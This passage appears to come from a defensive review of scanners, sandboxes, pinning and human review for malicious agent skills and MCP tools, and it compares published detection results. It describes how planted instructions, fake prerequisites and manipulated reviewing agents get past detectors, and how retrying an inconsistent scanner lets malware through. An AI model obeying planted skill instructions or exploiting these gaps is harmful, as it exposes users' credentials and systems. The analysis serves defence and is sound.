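A scanner looks for suspicious content and then decides whether what it finds is serious enough to block the tool. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how six open-source scanners handle both steps. AI-Infra-Guard starts each skill at 100 points and deducts some for every finding. It gives no final verdict, so the researchers counted a score of 60 or lower as a block. One serious finding or two moderate ones are enough to bring a skill down to that level.

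Hybrid scanners differ in how much control they give the model over findings. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings to those of the static rules but can't remove any, so switching it on can only increase the number of alarms. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has a model review all findings and discards those the model doesn't confirm. This review cut the false-positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0% with Qwen3.6 but raised it to 22.2% with GPT-5.4.

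### Five tests with known answers

To measure recall and false-positive rates, researchers need a collection in which they already know which items are malicious. Five groups built or assembled one in 2026:

- Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, had models write malicious functions of 13 kinds, from stealing files to tying up a graphics processor, and inserted them into real MCP tools. This is the only one of the five tests that used whole repositories.
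- Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, generated most of their malicious skills and kept only those whose attack showed up when an agent ran them in a sandbox. They added 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub, and used 4,000 of the site's most downloaded skills as the harmless group.
- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, pooled 13 public sources and held some of them back, to see how detectors cope with skills from an unfamiliar source.
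- Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, built a hybrid system and compared it with existing scanners on 140 skills that they hadn't used during development.
- Yang and colleagues drew on six public datasets, removed duplicates, and checked by hand the labels of the skills that came from real marketplaces.

The table shows selected results. The rates for Hu and colleagues are averages across attack types and repository types.

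| Test | Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: 5,727 malicious tools, 1,147 harmless repositories | VirusTotal (on 1,300 of the tools) | 0.3% | 0% |
| | Cisco MCP Scanner | 37% | 0.6% |
| | Semgrep, static rules | 43% | 17% |
| | Bandit, static rules | 86% | 63% |
| | Any of six scanners | 92% | 66% |
| Guo and colleagues: 3,944 malicious skills, 4,000 harmless | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
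| | Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| | Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| | AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| | Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| | Sentry Skill Scanner with a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Wang and colleagues: 839 malicious skills, 545 harmless, all from unfamiliar sources | SkillSpector, rules only | 0% | 0.6% |
| | Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
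| | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| | Classifier trained on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues: 80 malicious skills, 60 harmless | YARA, signatures | 91% | 82% |
| | Cisco Skill Scanner, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| | Cisco Skill Scanner with a small model | 85% | 67% |
| | The researchers' own hybrid | 85% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues: 886 malicious skills, 591 harmless | ClawHub's own static rules | 7.4% | 0% |
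| | Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| | Cisco Skill Scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| | skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| | skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

Skill-vetter, a free set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a review, has the best balance in the table between catching malicious skills and allowing harmless ones. With GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, it caught slightly more malicious skills but blocked about five times as many harmless ones.

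Cisco's Skill Scanner appears in four of the tests, and its recall without a model ranges from 2.5% to 91%. The tests used different collections and different settings. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, Yang and colleagues counted only findings that the scanner rated high or critical, and Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text. A scanner's recall figure therefore means little without knowing which findings counted as a detection.

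VirusTotal's near-zero recall in the test by Hu and colleagues is unsurprising. A model had just written the malicious functions, so no antivirus company could have had signatures for them.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless skills when they split the whole collection at random, but 62.4% when they held back entire sources for testing, though it still caught nearly all the malicious ones. It had partly learned what harmless skills look like in its training sources. One held-back source supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills and 293 of the 340 false alarms, so a different choice of sources could give a very different rate. Still, a generator that accepts any public repository will constantly receive material from unfamiliar sources.

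### What a sandbox run adds

The hybrid built by Truong-Le and colleagues passes each skill through three stages. Static rules search the files for suspicious patterns. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then spends up to five minutes trying out the skill in a container, skips anything dangerous and records what it skipped. Finally, a group of Qwen models weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. The researchers tested the final stage with different kinds of evidence:

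| Evidence given to the final stage | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | False alarms, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

When given only static findings, the final stage flagged too few skills, perhaps because it treated the absence of serious findings as evidence of safety. Sandbox records improved results the most, and adding static findings to them caught five more malicious skills without any more false alarms.

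Some of the "dynamic" evidence may come from a stronger model reading the skill's files rather than from running the skill. The agent in the sandbox, Opus 4.8, was a much stronger model than the ones giving the verdict, and it read the files too. If it found a dangerous command there and declined to run it, the scoring rules still gave that observation at least 85 points out of 100, when 35 was enough for a skill to count as malicious. Giving Opus 4.8 the same files without a sandbox would separate the effect of running the skill from the effect of using a stronger model.

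The test was also small. Five false alarms among 60 skills is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 4% to 18%. Some of the skills labelled harmless had also not been independently checked.

### Malicious content that scanners noticed and let through

A scanner can miss an attack by failing to detect the malicious content, or by detecting it but not blocking it. Yang and colleagues went through the reports and logs behind 3,178 misses to find out which had happened. The same skill could count several times because they ran the scanners with different models.

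Leaving aside wrong labels and a few special cases, about 84% of the misses by scanners that relied only on static rules occurred because the scanner detected nothing. In most of these, no rule matched the malicious behaviour. In the others, the skill contained a request for the harmful action in ordinary English, with no command for a rule to match.

For scanners that used a model, the proportions were nearly reversed. In about 78% of their misses, the scanner had identified the malicious content at some point and still let the skill through. The reasons fall into a few categories:

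- The scanner rated the finding too low to trigger a block.
- A later review dismissed the finding because the skill contained no program that would carry out the instruction.
- The review treated the problem as outside the scanner's scope, for example as a matter of content quality.
- The scanner advised the user to fix the problem before installing the skill, but didn't block it.

The second reason matters because nearly all the malicious ClawHub skills in Koi's audit contained no malicious program of their own.

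Lowering the threshold for blocking a skill would catch more of these cases, but it would also block many harmless skills. For example, a warning about undeclared network access applied to 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the harmless ones.

The false alarms have a similar explanation. Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings behind them:

| What the scanner objected to | Share of findings |
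|---|---|
| Access to credentials, settings or other local data | 36% |
| Code that might be exploitable | 19% |
| A mismatch between the description and the behaviour | 12% |
| Text that resembles instructions to a model | 10% |
| Installing software or running outside code | 9% |
| Content that the scanner couldn't fully examine | 6% |
| Everything else | about 7% |

One blocked skill makes phone calls for the user through a commercial service. The scanner flagged it for sending an API key over the network, but the key went to the company that had issued it, which is how most paid services identify their customers. Truong-Le and colleagues describe a similar error by their own hybrid, which rejected a skill that looks up research. The skill used an API key, and its documentation gave the vendor's standard installation command. The hybrid's report called the command harmless before classifying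 the skill as malware.

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the causes they had found, then tested it on new skills. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on 150 harmless skills from one dataset fell from 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer malicious skills. Results were weaker on a dataset they had not used in the analysis, where skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 still missed about 114 of 154 malicious skills, slightly more than before the rewrite.

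Scanners that use a model can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran four of them three times on the same skills with Qwen3.6. Overall accuracy stayed nearly the same across runs, but individual verdicts changed. On a set of skills from real marketplaces, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% and SkillSpector on 57.4%. This set was unusually hard, since public datasets had originally labelled even its harmless skills as malicious. Still, a pipeline that repeats a failed scan until it passes would let through many of the skills that the scanner had correctly blocked.

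### Scanning whole marketplaces

Nobody knows in advance which skills on a real marketplace are malicious. In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub and compared the results of different scanners. The share flagged as malicious ranged from 3.8%, for Socket on Skills.sh, to 41.9%, for ClawHub's own scanner. Differences between these two marketplaces explain only part of the gap, because Cisco's scanner flagged similar shares of skills on both (14.0% and 16.7%).

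Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 72% of those were flagged by only one. All five flagged just 33 skills, or 0.12% of the total. That figure doesn't estimate how many skills are malicious, because if each scanner independently caught half of the malicious skills, all five would flag only about 3% of them. But the scanners can't all be right about the thousands of skills that only one of them flagged.

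Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether the surrounding project could explain the alarms. They drew a random sample of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based scanner had rated high-risk. For each skill, a model compared the instructions with the repository's README and up to 300 lines of its code. Of 2,887 skill-repository pairs, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per case.

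The result is good evidence that scanners flag a lot of behaviour that makes sense in context, but it doesn't show that the other 99.5% are harmless. An attacker who copies an entire project, as in the Paperclip case, would give a malicious skill a very convincing context. The sample also excluded ClawHub, whose skills don't come with a GitHub repository. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all harmless, but even if one in ten flagged repositories were malicious, a set of 18 would contain none 15% of the time.

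*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports a larger human review and describes a detector based on attention. Attention is the weight a language model gives to different passages as it processes text. A planted instruction has to attract attention to have any effect, so the detector uses a small model to find the passages that attract the most and sends only those to a larger model for judgment. In a laboratory test on 21 malicious skills, the ten highest-ranked passages included the planted instruction 95% of the time.

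Etteib and colleagues scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces. Human reviewers checked 359 of the flagged skills and confirmed 131 (36%) as malicious. Of these 131, 82 posed as harmless, and the two existing scanners used for comparison had missed most of those 82. Another 80 of the reviewed skills were tools for attacking other people's systems. Counting them as malicious would raise the share to 59%, so the detector's apparent accuracy depends heavily on whether "malicious" means harmful to the user or harmful to anyone.

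The 131 confirmed cases amount to about one skill in a thousand. The detector misses some attacks, so the true share must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. By comparison, Yang and colleagues had SkillSpector reports for 84,560 ClawHub skills, and the scanner advised against installing 45.8% of them.

### Why a ranking can reverse in the wild

A scanner's recall is an average over different kinds of attack, so it depends on how common each kind is in the test. Guo and colleagues compared their full collection with the 703 malicious skills that they had found on ClawHub:

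| Scanner | Recall on the full collection | Recall on skills from ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |

VirusTotal overtook AI-Infra-Guard because 609 of the 703 skills delivered malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those and AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.9%. On the other 94 skills, the published rates imply that VirusTotal caught about 13 and AI-Infra-Guard about 76. At these rates, VirusTotal catches more attacks overall only if malware delivery makes up more than about 72% of them. The ranking could therefore reverse again if attackers changed their methods, even if the scanners stayed the same.

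The 703 ClawHub skills are also limited in variety. Two accounts published 81% of them, and only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates. Guo and colleagues had found many of the skills by following up public reports of attacks, so antivirus companies probably had time to add signatures before the test. VirusTotal's recall is likely to be lower on the day a new attack appears.

The labels used to test scanners are also open to dispute. Yang and colleagues re-examined 350 distinct marketplace skills that two public datasets had labelled malicious, and confirmed that 243 were. They judged the rest to be harmless, risky without hostile intent, or unclear. If a scanner correctly passed one of the harmless skills, the original tests would have counted that as an error.

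### One hundred malicious tools in ten thousand

About half of the skills in most of these tests were malicious. On a public site the share is much smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a collection of 10,000 tools contains 100 malicious ones. A scanner with a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.55, like Cisco's when any alert counts, gives these results:

- It catches 0.91 × 100 = 91 malicious tools and misses 9.
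- It wrongly flags 0.55 × 9,900 = 5,445 harmless tools.

Only 91 of its 5,536 alarms are correct, or one in 61. The table repeats the calculation for three other scanners, assuming that their measured rates would hold in this collection:

| Scanner | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, any alert counts | 91 | 9 | 5,445 | 1.6% |
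| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 71 | 203 | 12% |
| Hybrid by Truong-Le and colleagues | 85 | 15 | 825 | 9% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93 | 7 | 622 | 13% |

A scanner that caught 90% of malicious tools would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. In the five tests, the scanners with false-positive rates that low caught at most 37% of malicious items. If only 10 of the 10,000 tools were malicious, the required rate would be about 0.09%.

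Scanners can also rank differently when malicious skills are rare. Guo and colleagues scored each scanner with F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Sentry's scanner had the highest F1, at 88.6%, and Snyk's had 43.8%. If 1% of the skills were malicious and each scanner's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, Sentry's F1 would fall to about 8% and Snyk's to about 17%. However, F1 is a poor basis for choosing between them because it doesn't reflect how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do.

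A marketplace with paid reviewers can have them check every alarm. At ten minutes per alarm, this would take about 920 hours with the Cisco setting and 39 with Snyk's scanner, but Snyk's would miss 71 of the malicious tools, so reviewers would never see them. An automatic pipeline has no reviewers, so each alarm must either stop the conversion or have no effect. If alarms stop the conversion, the pipeline would refuse more than half of all harmless repositories with the Cisco setting and only 2% with Snyk's scanner, but with Snyk's it would also convert most of the malicious ones.

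How much it matters when a scanner rejects a harmless repository depends on how the pipeline found it. ToolRosella's search can return 50 candidates, so the pipeline may simply use the next one. A user who asks for a particular repository has no substitute, and will be tempted to switch off a scanner that blocks it.

A pipeline could use a second, more careful scanner to check the first one's alarms. If the two made errors independently, using skill-vetter to check the Cisco setting's alarms would leave about 85 malicious tools caught and 340 false alarms. Their errors probably overlap, though, because both react to credentials and installation commands. Guo and colleagues tried using older tools, made for software packages and prompt injection, to confirm the verdicts of the best skill scanners. The best-scoring combination raised AI-Infra-Guard's F1 only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

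### From skills to whole repositories

Scanners should have one advantage with a repository that someone wants to convert, because it is mostly code, while a skill is mostly text. Holzbauer and colleagues found that only 12% to 16% of skills contained a script, except on ClawHub, where 44% did. In tests by Guo and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks carried out in code but only 74.8% of those that relied on instructions to the agent.

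Scanners are more likely to wrongly flag larger repositories, because each additional file is another chance for a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly flagged 2% of files and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of harmless repositories with 50 files. Flags added up in a similar way on Skills.sh, where 19% of the skills had been flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of the repositories contained a flagged skill. Size can also cause misses, because some model-based scanners pass only part of a large package to the model, and reading all of a repository would cost more.

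The experiment by Hu and colleagues is the closest match to a converted repository, and it shows that recall itself can be misleading in that setting. Bandit flagged none of the 100 standalone file-encrypting tools they tested. When they inserted the same functions into real tools, Bandit flagged 69% of the results. The surrounding code probably set off many of those alarms, since Bandit also flags 63% of harmless repositories. When that happens, the test counts a detection even though the warning directs the reviewer to the wrong code.

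Tying up a graphics processor may be especially hard to recognize as harmful in scientific software, because many research programs are meant to run long, heavy computations. When the inserted function did this, two of the six scanners raised no alarm on any of the tools, three flagged fewer than half, and only Bandit flagged most of them. Scanners that read a repository's own files may also never inspect the packages it installs.

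Even in this experiment, 88% of the tools had fewer than 100 lines of code. None of the five groups scanned tools generated automatically from repositories or let an attacker revise a rejected tool and resubmit it, which anyone can do on a public site.

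## Limiting the damage of what inspection misses

Every scanner in those tests missed some malicious tools, so a pipeline that converts enough repositories will eventually accept one. Other measures don't depend on recognizing malicious code. They restrict what a tool can reach, have a person decide whether to accept it, prevent it from changing afterwards, or make the agent more careful when using it. Researchers have tested few of these measures against an attacker.

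### Isolation during conversion

Code2MCP converts each repository in an isolated worker, with the network off by default while it tests the new server. If a repository can't work without an outside service, Code2MCP lets it contact only approved addresses.

The network block is described only for the testing stage. Installation comes earlier and usually has to download packages. If the network is open then, a hostile package can send out whatever it finds in the worker. A stricter generator could download the package files first and install them with the network off. It would also keep secrets out of the worker, which takes care because a generator often needs an API key to call its model.

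Docker, a company whose containers are a common way to isolate software, faced a similar problem when it began using AI agents to review MCP servers for its public catalogue. A comment or filename in the code could manipulate the reviewing agent, so Docker (2025) treats the agent itself as untrusted:

- The agent works on a temporary copy of the code, which it can read but not change.
- It can write only to one output folder. A separate program takes a report and a list of labels from there and discards everything else.
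- The container has no direct internet access. A proxy outside it forwards requests to the model's provider and adds the API key on the way, so the key never enters the container.

A generator could use much the same design, but it has to output a program instead of a report, and someone will then run that program elsewhere. Neither Docker nor Ouyang and colleagues report trying to break through their own isolation.

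### Controls on the finished tool

Di and colleagues propose four controls for tools made by ToolRosella. The table applies them to the photographer's image converter:

| Proposed control | Effect on the image converter | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Path limits | The tool can open files only in the pictures folder. | It overwrites the wrong picture in that folder. |
| Validated arguments | A filename can't change the structure of the command. | The filename is valid but refers to the wrong picture. |
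| Resource caps | The system stops a conversion that uses too much time or memory. | Many small conversions add up to a large bill. |
| Checks before high-impact calls | The user has to confirm before the tool replaces a file. | The user approves out of habit. |

Di and colleagues evaluated none of these as defences. ToolRosella's wrappers already convert parameters to the expected type, but this is meant to prevent malfunctions. It would not catch a shell command hidden in a filename, because the filename is still valid text.

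A check inside the wrapper examines only the arguments that the agent sends, which can be enough if the code behind the wrapper isn't malicious. But malicious code in the repository runs as part of the same program and can open any file without going through the check. A container restricts the whole program, including any malicious code. Di and colleagues list path checks and containers together, but only containers offer much protection against malicious code.

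There is some evidence that sandboxes can stop file access without breaking a tool. In the survey of credential leaks by Huang and colleagues, a sandbox blocked every confirmed attack while ordinary calls to the same tools still worked. But a case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox blocked it, so the result can't show how often sandboxes fail.

To add checks before high-impact calls, someone has to decide which tools are high-impact. Di and colleagues suggest running low-risk retrieval and analysis tools automatically and, before running the others, inspecting their scope, estimating the resources they will use or asking for confirmation. If the generator classifies tools by reading the repository's documentation, the author of the untrusted code can influence which tools skip these checks.

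### Misuse of access that a tool needs

Isolation can't stop a tool from misusing access it needs for its job. An email tool needs a connection to the email service, a key for the account and the text of each message. A sandbox that allowed only these would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the hidden copy went out through the same service as the original email.

MCP servers can have extensive access. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes an administrator's workstation at the security company Corelight whose MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall, in one week. A sandbox would have to permit these connections, so malicious code in any package the servers use could exploit them.

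Narrower permissions, such as a key that can only read data, limit the damage from malicious code, coding flaws and manipulated models. But some tasks need a powerful key, and an email tool, for example, has to be able to write to new recipients. A program outside the tool could compare the recipients of each outgoing message with those in the call the user approved. That check would have caught postmark-mcp, but someone has to think of such a rule for every kind of tool.

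Many scientific tools are easier to contain. A program that analyses a protein sequence may need no network access, no password and no file except its input. In a container that provides only what the program needs, malicious code would have little to steal, although it could still return a wrong answer or a result that contains instructions to the model.

### Review before use

OpenTools, a shared collection of agent tools, puts a person between conversion and use. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, describe the process:

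1. A contributor uploads a Python program and its documentation.
2. A converter with fixed rules, not a language model, builds the wrapper from the types that the programmer declared for each parameter. If it can't tell which function to expose, it reports an error instead of guessing.
3. An analyser reads the code without running it and lists what the code can do, such as read credentials, write files, use the network or start other programs. Other scanners, including Bandit and Semgrep, add their findings if they are available. The report names any scanner that didn't run, so a missing check doesn't look like a pass.
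4. The contributor can ask a language model for advice. The model receives a cleaned summary of the evidence but not the source code, which also makes it harder for a comment in the code to manipulate it.
5. A maintainer runs functional tests on selected tools that meet the risk policy, then decides whether to accept them.

Reading the code before running it avoids a weakness of Code2MCP, which installs packages before its analysis. However, the maintainers run the tests locally, and Dang and colleagues list stronger isolation for testing as future work.

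Their experiments measured whether agents solved more tasks with the 42 tools in OpenTools than with an older collection of 13. With one agent design and the stronger of two models, the average score rose from 74.2% to 78.1%. They didn't test how many malicious tools the process would stop, and they acknowledge that scanning can't guarantee safety. The human decision may be the best part of the design, but it is also the slowest, and Bandit's many false alarms would give the maintainer more to read.

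### Where to spend scarce review

Agent skills alone are too numerous for people to read, with about 1.6 million distinct ones on GitHub. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) investigated which repositories reviewers should check first. It used each repository's change history to trace how developers copy skills from one another, across about 2.2 million cases in which a repository acquired a skill. A few repositories were the source of almost all copies.

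Seddik used data from before 1 April 2026 to fit a model predicting which repositories others would copy from, based on each repository's number of skills, how often others had already copied from it, its stars and its age. Seddik then replayed the following months as if reviewers had checked 100 repositories on that date and removed every high-risk skill in them. Checking the 100 that the model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 with the most stars.

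Even a ranking made with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of later adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills that weren't there to review in April. Reviewers have some time to catch these, since few of a new skill's eventual adopters take it up in its first week. Even without the full model, ranking repositories by how often others had already copied from them identified four times as many later copies as ranking by stars did.

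Seddik's flags mark skills that include programs, approve tools in advance or tell the agent to do something risky. Many of these skills are harmless, and a real reviewer would leave those in place, so the 14.9% is not a share of attacks prevented. The workload is also larger than it sounds, because 100 repositories can hold far more than 100 skills.

Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis for repositories converted into tools. The percentages may not apply to converted repositories, because skills spread mostly when developers copy whole collections, whereas a generator usually converts one repository for one purpose. The weak result for stars still matters for ToolRosella, which relies on stars to rank its search results.

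### Keeping a verdict valid

An inspection covers one version of a tool. Some tools turn malicious after release, but ordinary development also makes old inspection results out of date. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of 18 per server. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Edited tool descriptions and new tools were among the most common changes. A reviewer who approved the first version of a server would therefore have read only some of the text and code that an agent uses later.

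The usual remedy is to pin the version, which means telling the installer to use one exact release. A pin can refer to a tag, a label such as "version 2.1", but a publisher can move a tag to different code. A commit hash is safer because it is calculated from the contents, so different code has a different hash. Docker requires a commit hash for every server it builds for its catalogue.

Pinning the server doesn't necessarily pin the packages it uses. At Corelight, one server ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks, although nobody had changed its settings and its version number stayed the same. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles encryption. Zorz explains the cause for one such server. Its project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, but the program that started the server ignored this file and chose new versions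 whenever it rebuilt the installation. Corelight also examined 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method fetched packages from a public registry at every start, installation or build.

Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, switching off update checks and starting the installed copy directly. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the list of packages never changed. The test was small and had no attacker, but it shows that freezing a server is practical.

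Software must also enforce the pin. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that a flaw in four popular coding agents let a repository's owner replace a pinned plugin with malicious code. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, no plugin marketplace could fix the flaw, so users had to update the agents.

Freezing a server blocks security fixes as well as hostile updates. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have downloaded that day. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes a related problem in which agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data. Freezing one of these servers would preserve its flaws indefinitely.

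A converted repository has the same problem because it is a copy, and repairs to the original don't reach copies automatically. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copied skills received a later change to their source. An earlier study that Seddik cites found that 47% to 84% of copied code files received security fixes from the original.

Pinning therefore works best with repeat inspection, and Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, advises a new review before every change to a pinned version. Docker has automated part of this with a program that checks every night for new versions of the servers in the catalogue and opens a separate proposal for each update. AI agents then review the changes, and a critical finding blocks the update. In December 2025 people still read all the reports, but Docker planned to approve most updates automatically later. The agents had found coding mistakes that affected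 security but nothing malicious, so their record doesn't show how well they would recognize an attack.

Comparing versions suits a case like postmark-mcp, but is less useful if the malicious code was there from the start. Docker also intends to review whole programs regularly.

A wrapper made by a repository generator needs to be pinned separately from the repository. Ouyang and colleagues ran Code2MCP's models at a setting that makes their output partly random, so two conversions of the same commit can produce different wrappers. Anyone who inspects a generated server should keep the exact files they inspected, along with a lock file for the packages those files use. Converting the repository again creates a new program that needs its own inspection.

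A user can't pin a remote server to one version, because its owner controls what runs. The agent application could store the tool definitions that the user approved and ask for approval again when they change. This would reveal an edited description but not a change in the code behind it. Users would also see many warnings about harmless changes, since developers often edit descriptions for legitimate reasons.

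### Guiding the model

It may be possible to keep the model from triggering a known type of flaw in a server. SPELLSMITH, by Shi and colleagues, does this without changing the server's code. From a tool's name, description and parameters, it estimates which sensitive operations the tool can perform and which arguments could carry an attack. It then adds a warning to the description, with instructions on which calls to refuse. Before a call goes ahead, the model must also reconsider whether the request, the tool and the arguments make sense together, a step called reflection.

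They tested it with 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws in 45 servers, using the model GPT-4o. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Warning in the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about this family of flaws | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
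| Warning about the flaw that SPELLSMITH identified | 9.09% | 0.13% |

With both measures, an attack succeeded for only one of the 792 prompts. Reflection alone accounts for most of the improvement. A warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general warning, and nearly as well as the one SPELLSMITH chose. The warnings may therefore work largely by making the model more cautious overall, rather than by identifying the specific flaw to avoid.

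Extra suspicion could also make the model refuse legitimate requests. All the prompts in this test were malicious, so the results don't show how often that happens. It is also unknown how often safety reminders would cause such refusals in a model that converts repositories.

The main objection to SPELLSMITH is that the flaw remains in the code, so the server is protected only if the model obeys the warning. A different model may ignore it, and an attacker who knows about it can look for wording that gets around it. Fixing the code avoids both problems but takes more work, and someone waiting for a fix could use SPELLSMITH in the meantime.

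SPELLSMITH also assumes an honest server. It can't restrain malicious code, which does its harm whether or not the model is careful about arguments.

### Open conversion or a curated inventory

Developers disagree about whether agents should be able to use any suitable repository, with containment to limit the damage, or only tools that someone has already accepted.

The argument for open conversion is coverage. Di and colleagues tested agents in 23 scientific fields, chosen because two curated systems, SciToolAgent and the chemistry agent ChemCrow, lacked tools for them. ToolRosella's agent completed 82.5% of the tasks on average, while both curated systems completed none. Because of how the fields were chosen, the zeros are weak evidence of how good the curated systems are at their own work. ToolRosella's pool also included tools that human engineers had finished. Still, a carefully reviewed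 inventory doesn't help a scientist in one of these fields if it lacks the right tool, and the scientist may then install an unreviewed tool with no containment.

Supporters of open conversion accept that agents will run code no one has read. Their case depends on containment, which is weakest for tools that need valuable credentials.

Curation leaves gaps and causes delays, but someone is responsible for the decision to include each tool. OpenTools had 42 tools in its experiments, compared with 1,580 in ToolRosella's pool. Curation also takes continuing work, because each update to a tool can invalidate an earlier decision.

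The better choice depends mainly on what the tool needs to access. If a tool only runs a calculation on an input file, a container without network access removes most of the danger, and the gain in coverage probably justifies using unreviewed code. For a tool that sends email or manages a firewall, the container must allow the actions that could do harm, so a person should review the tool and its updates before an agent uses them.

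The two approaches can also work in sequence. A generator could convert a repository into a tool that runs in a strict container, and maintainers could review the tool once enough people wanted it or someone needed to give it credentials. Reviewers would then spend their time on tools that people use, although the first users would run them before anyone had read the code.
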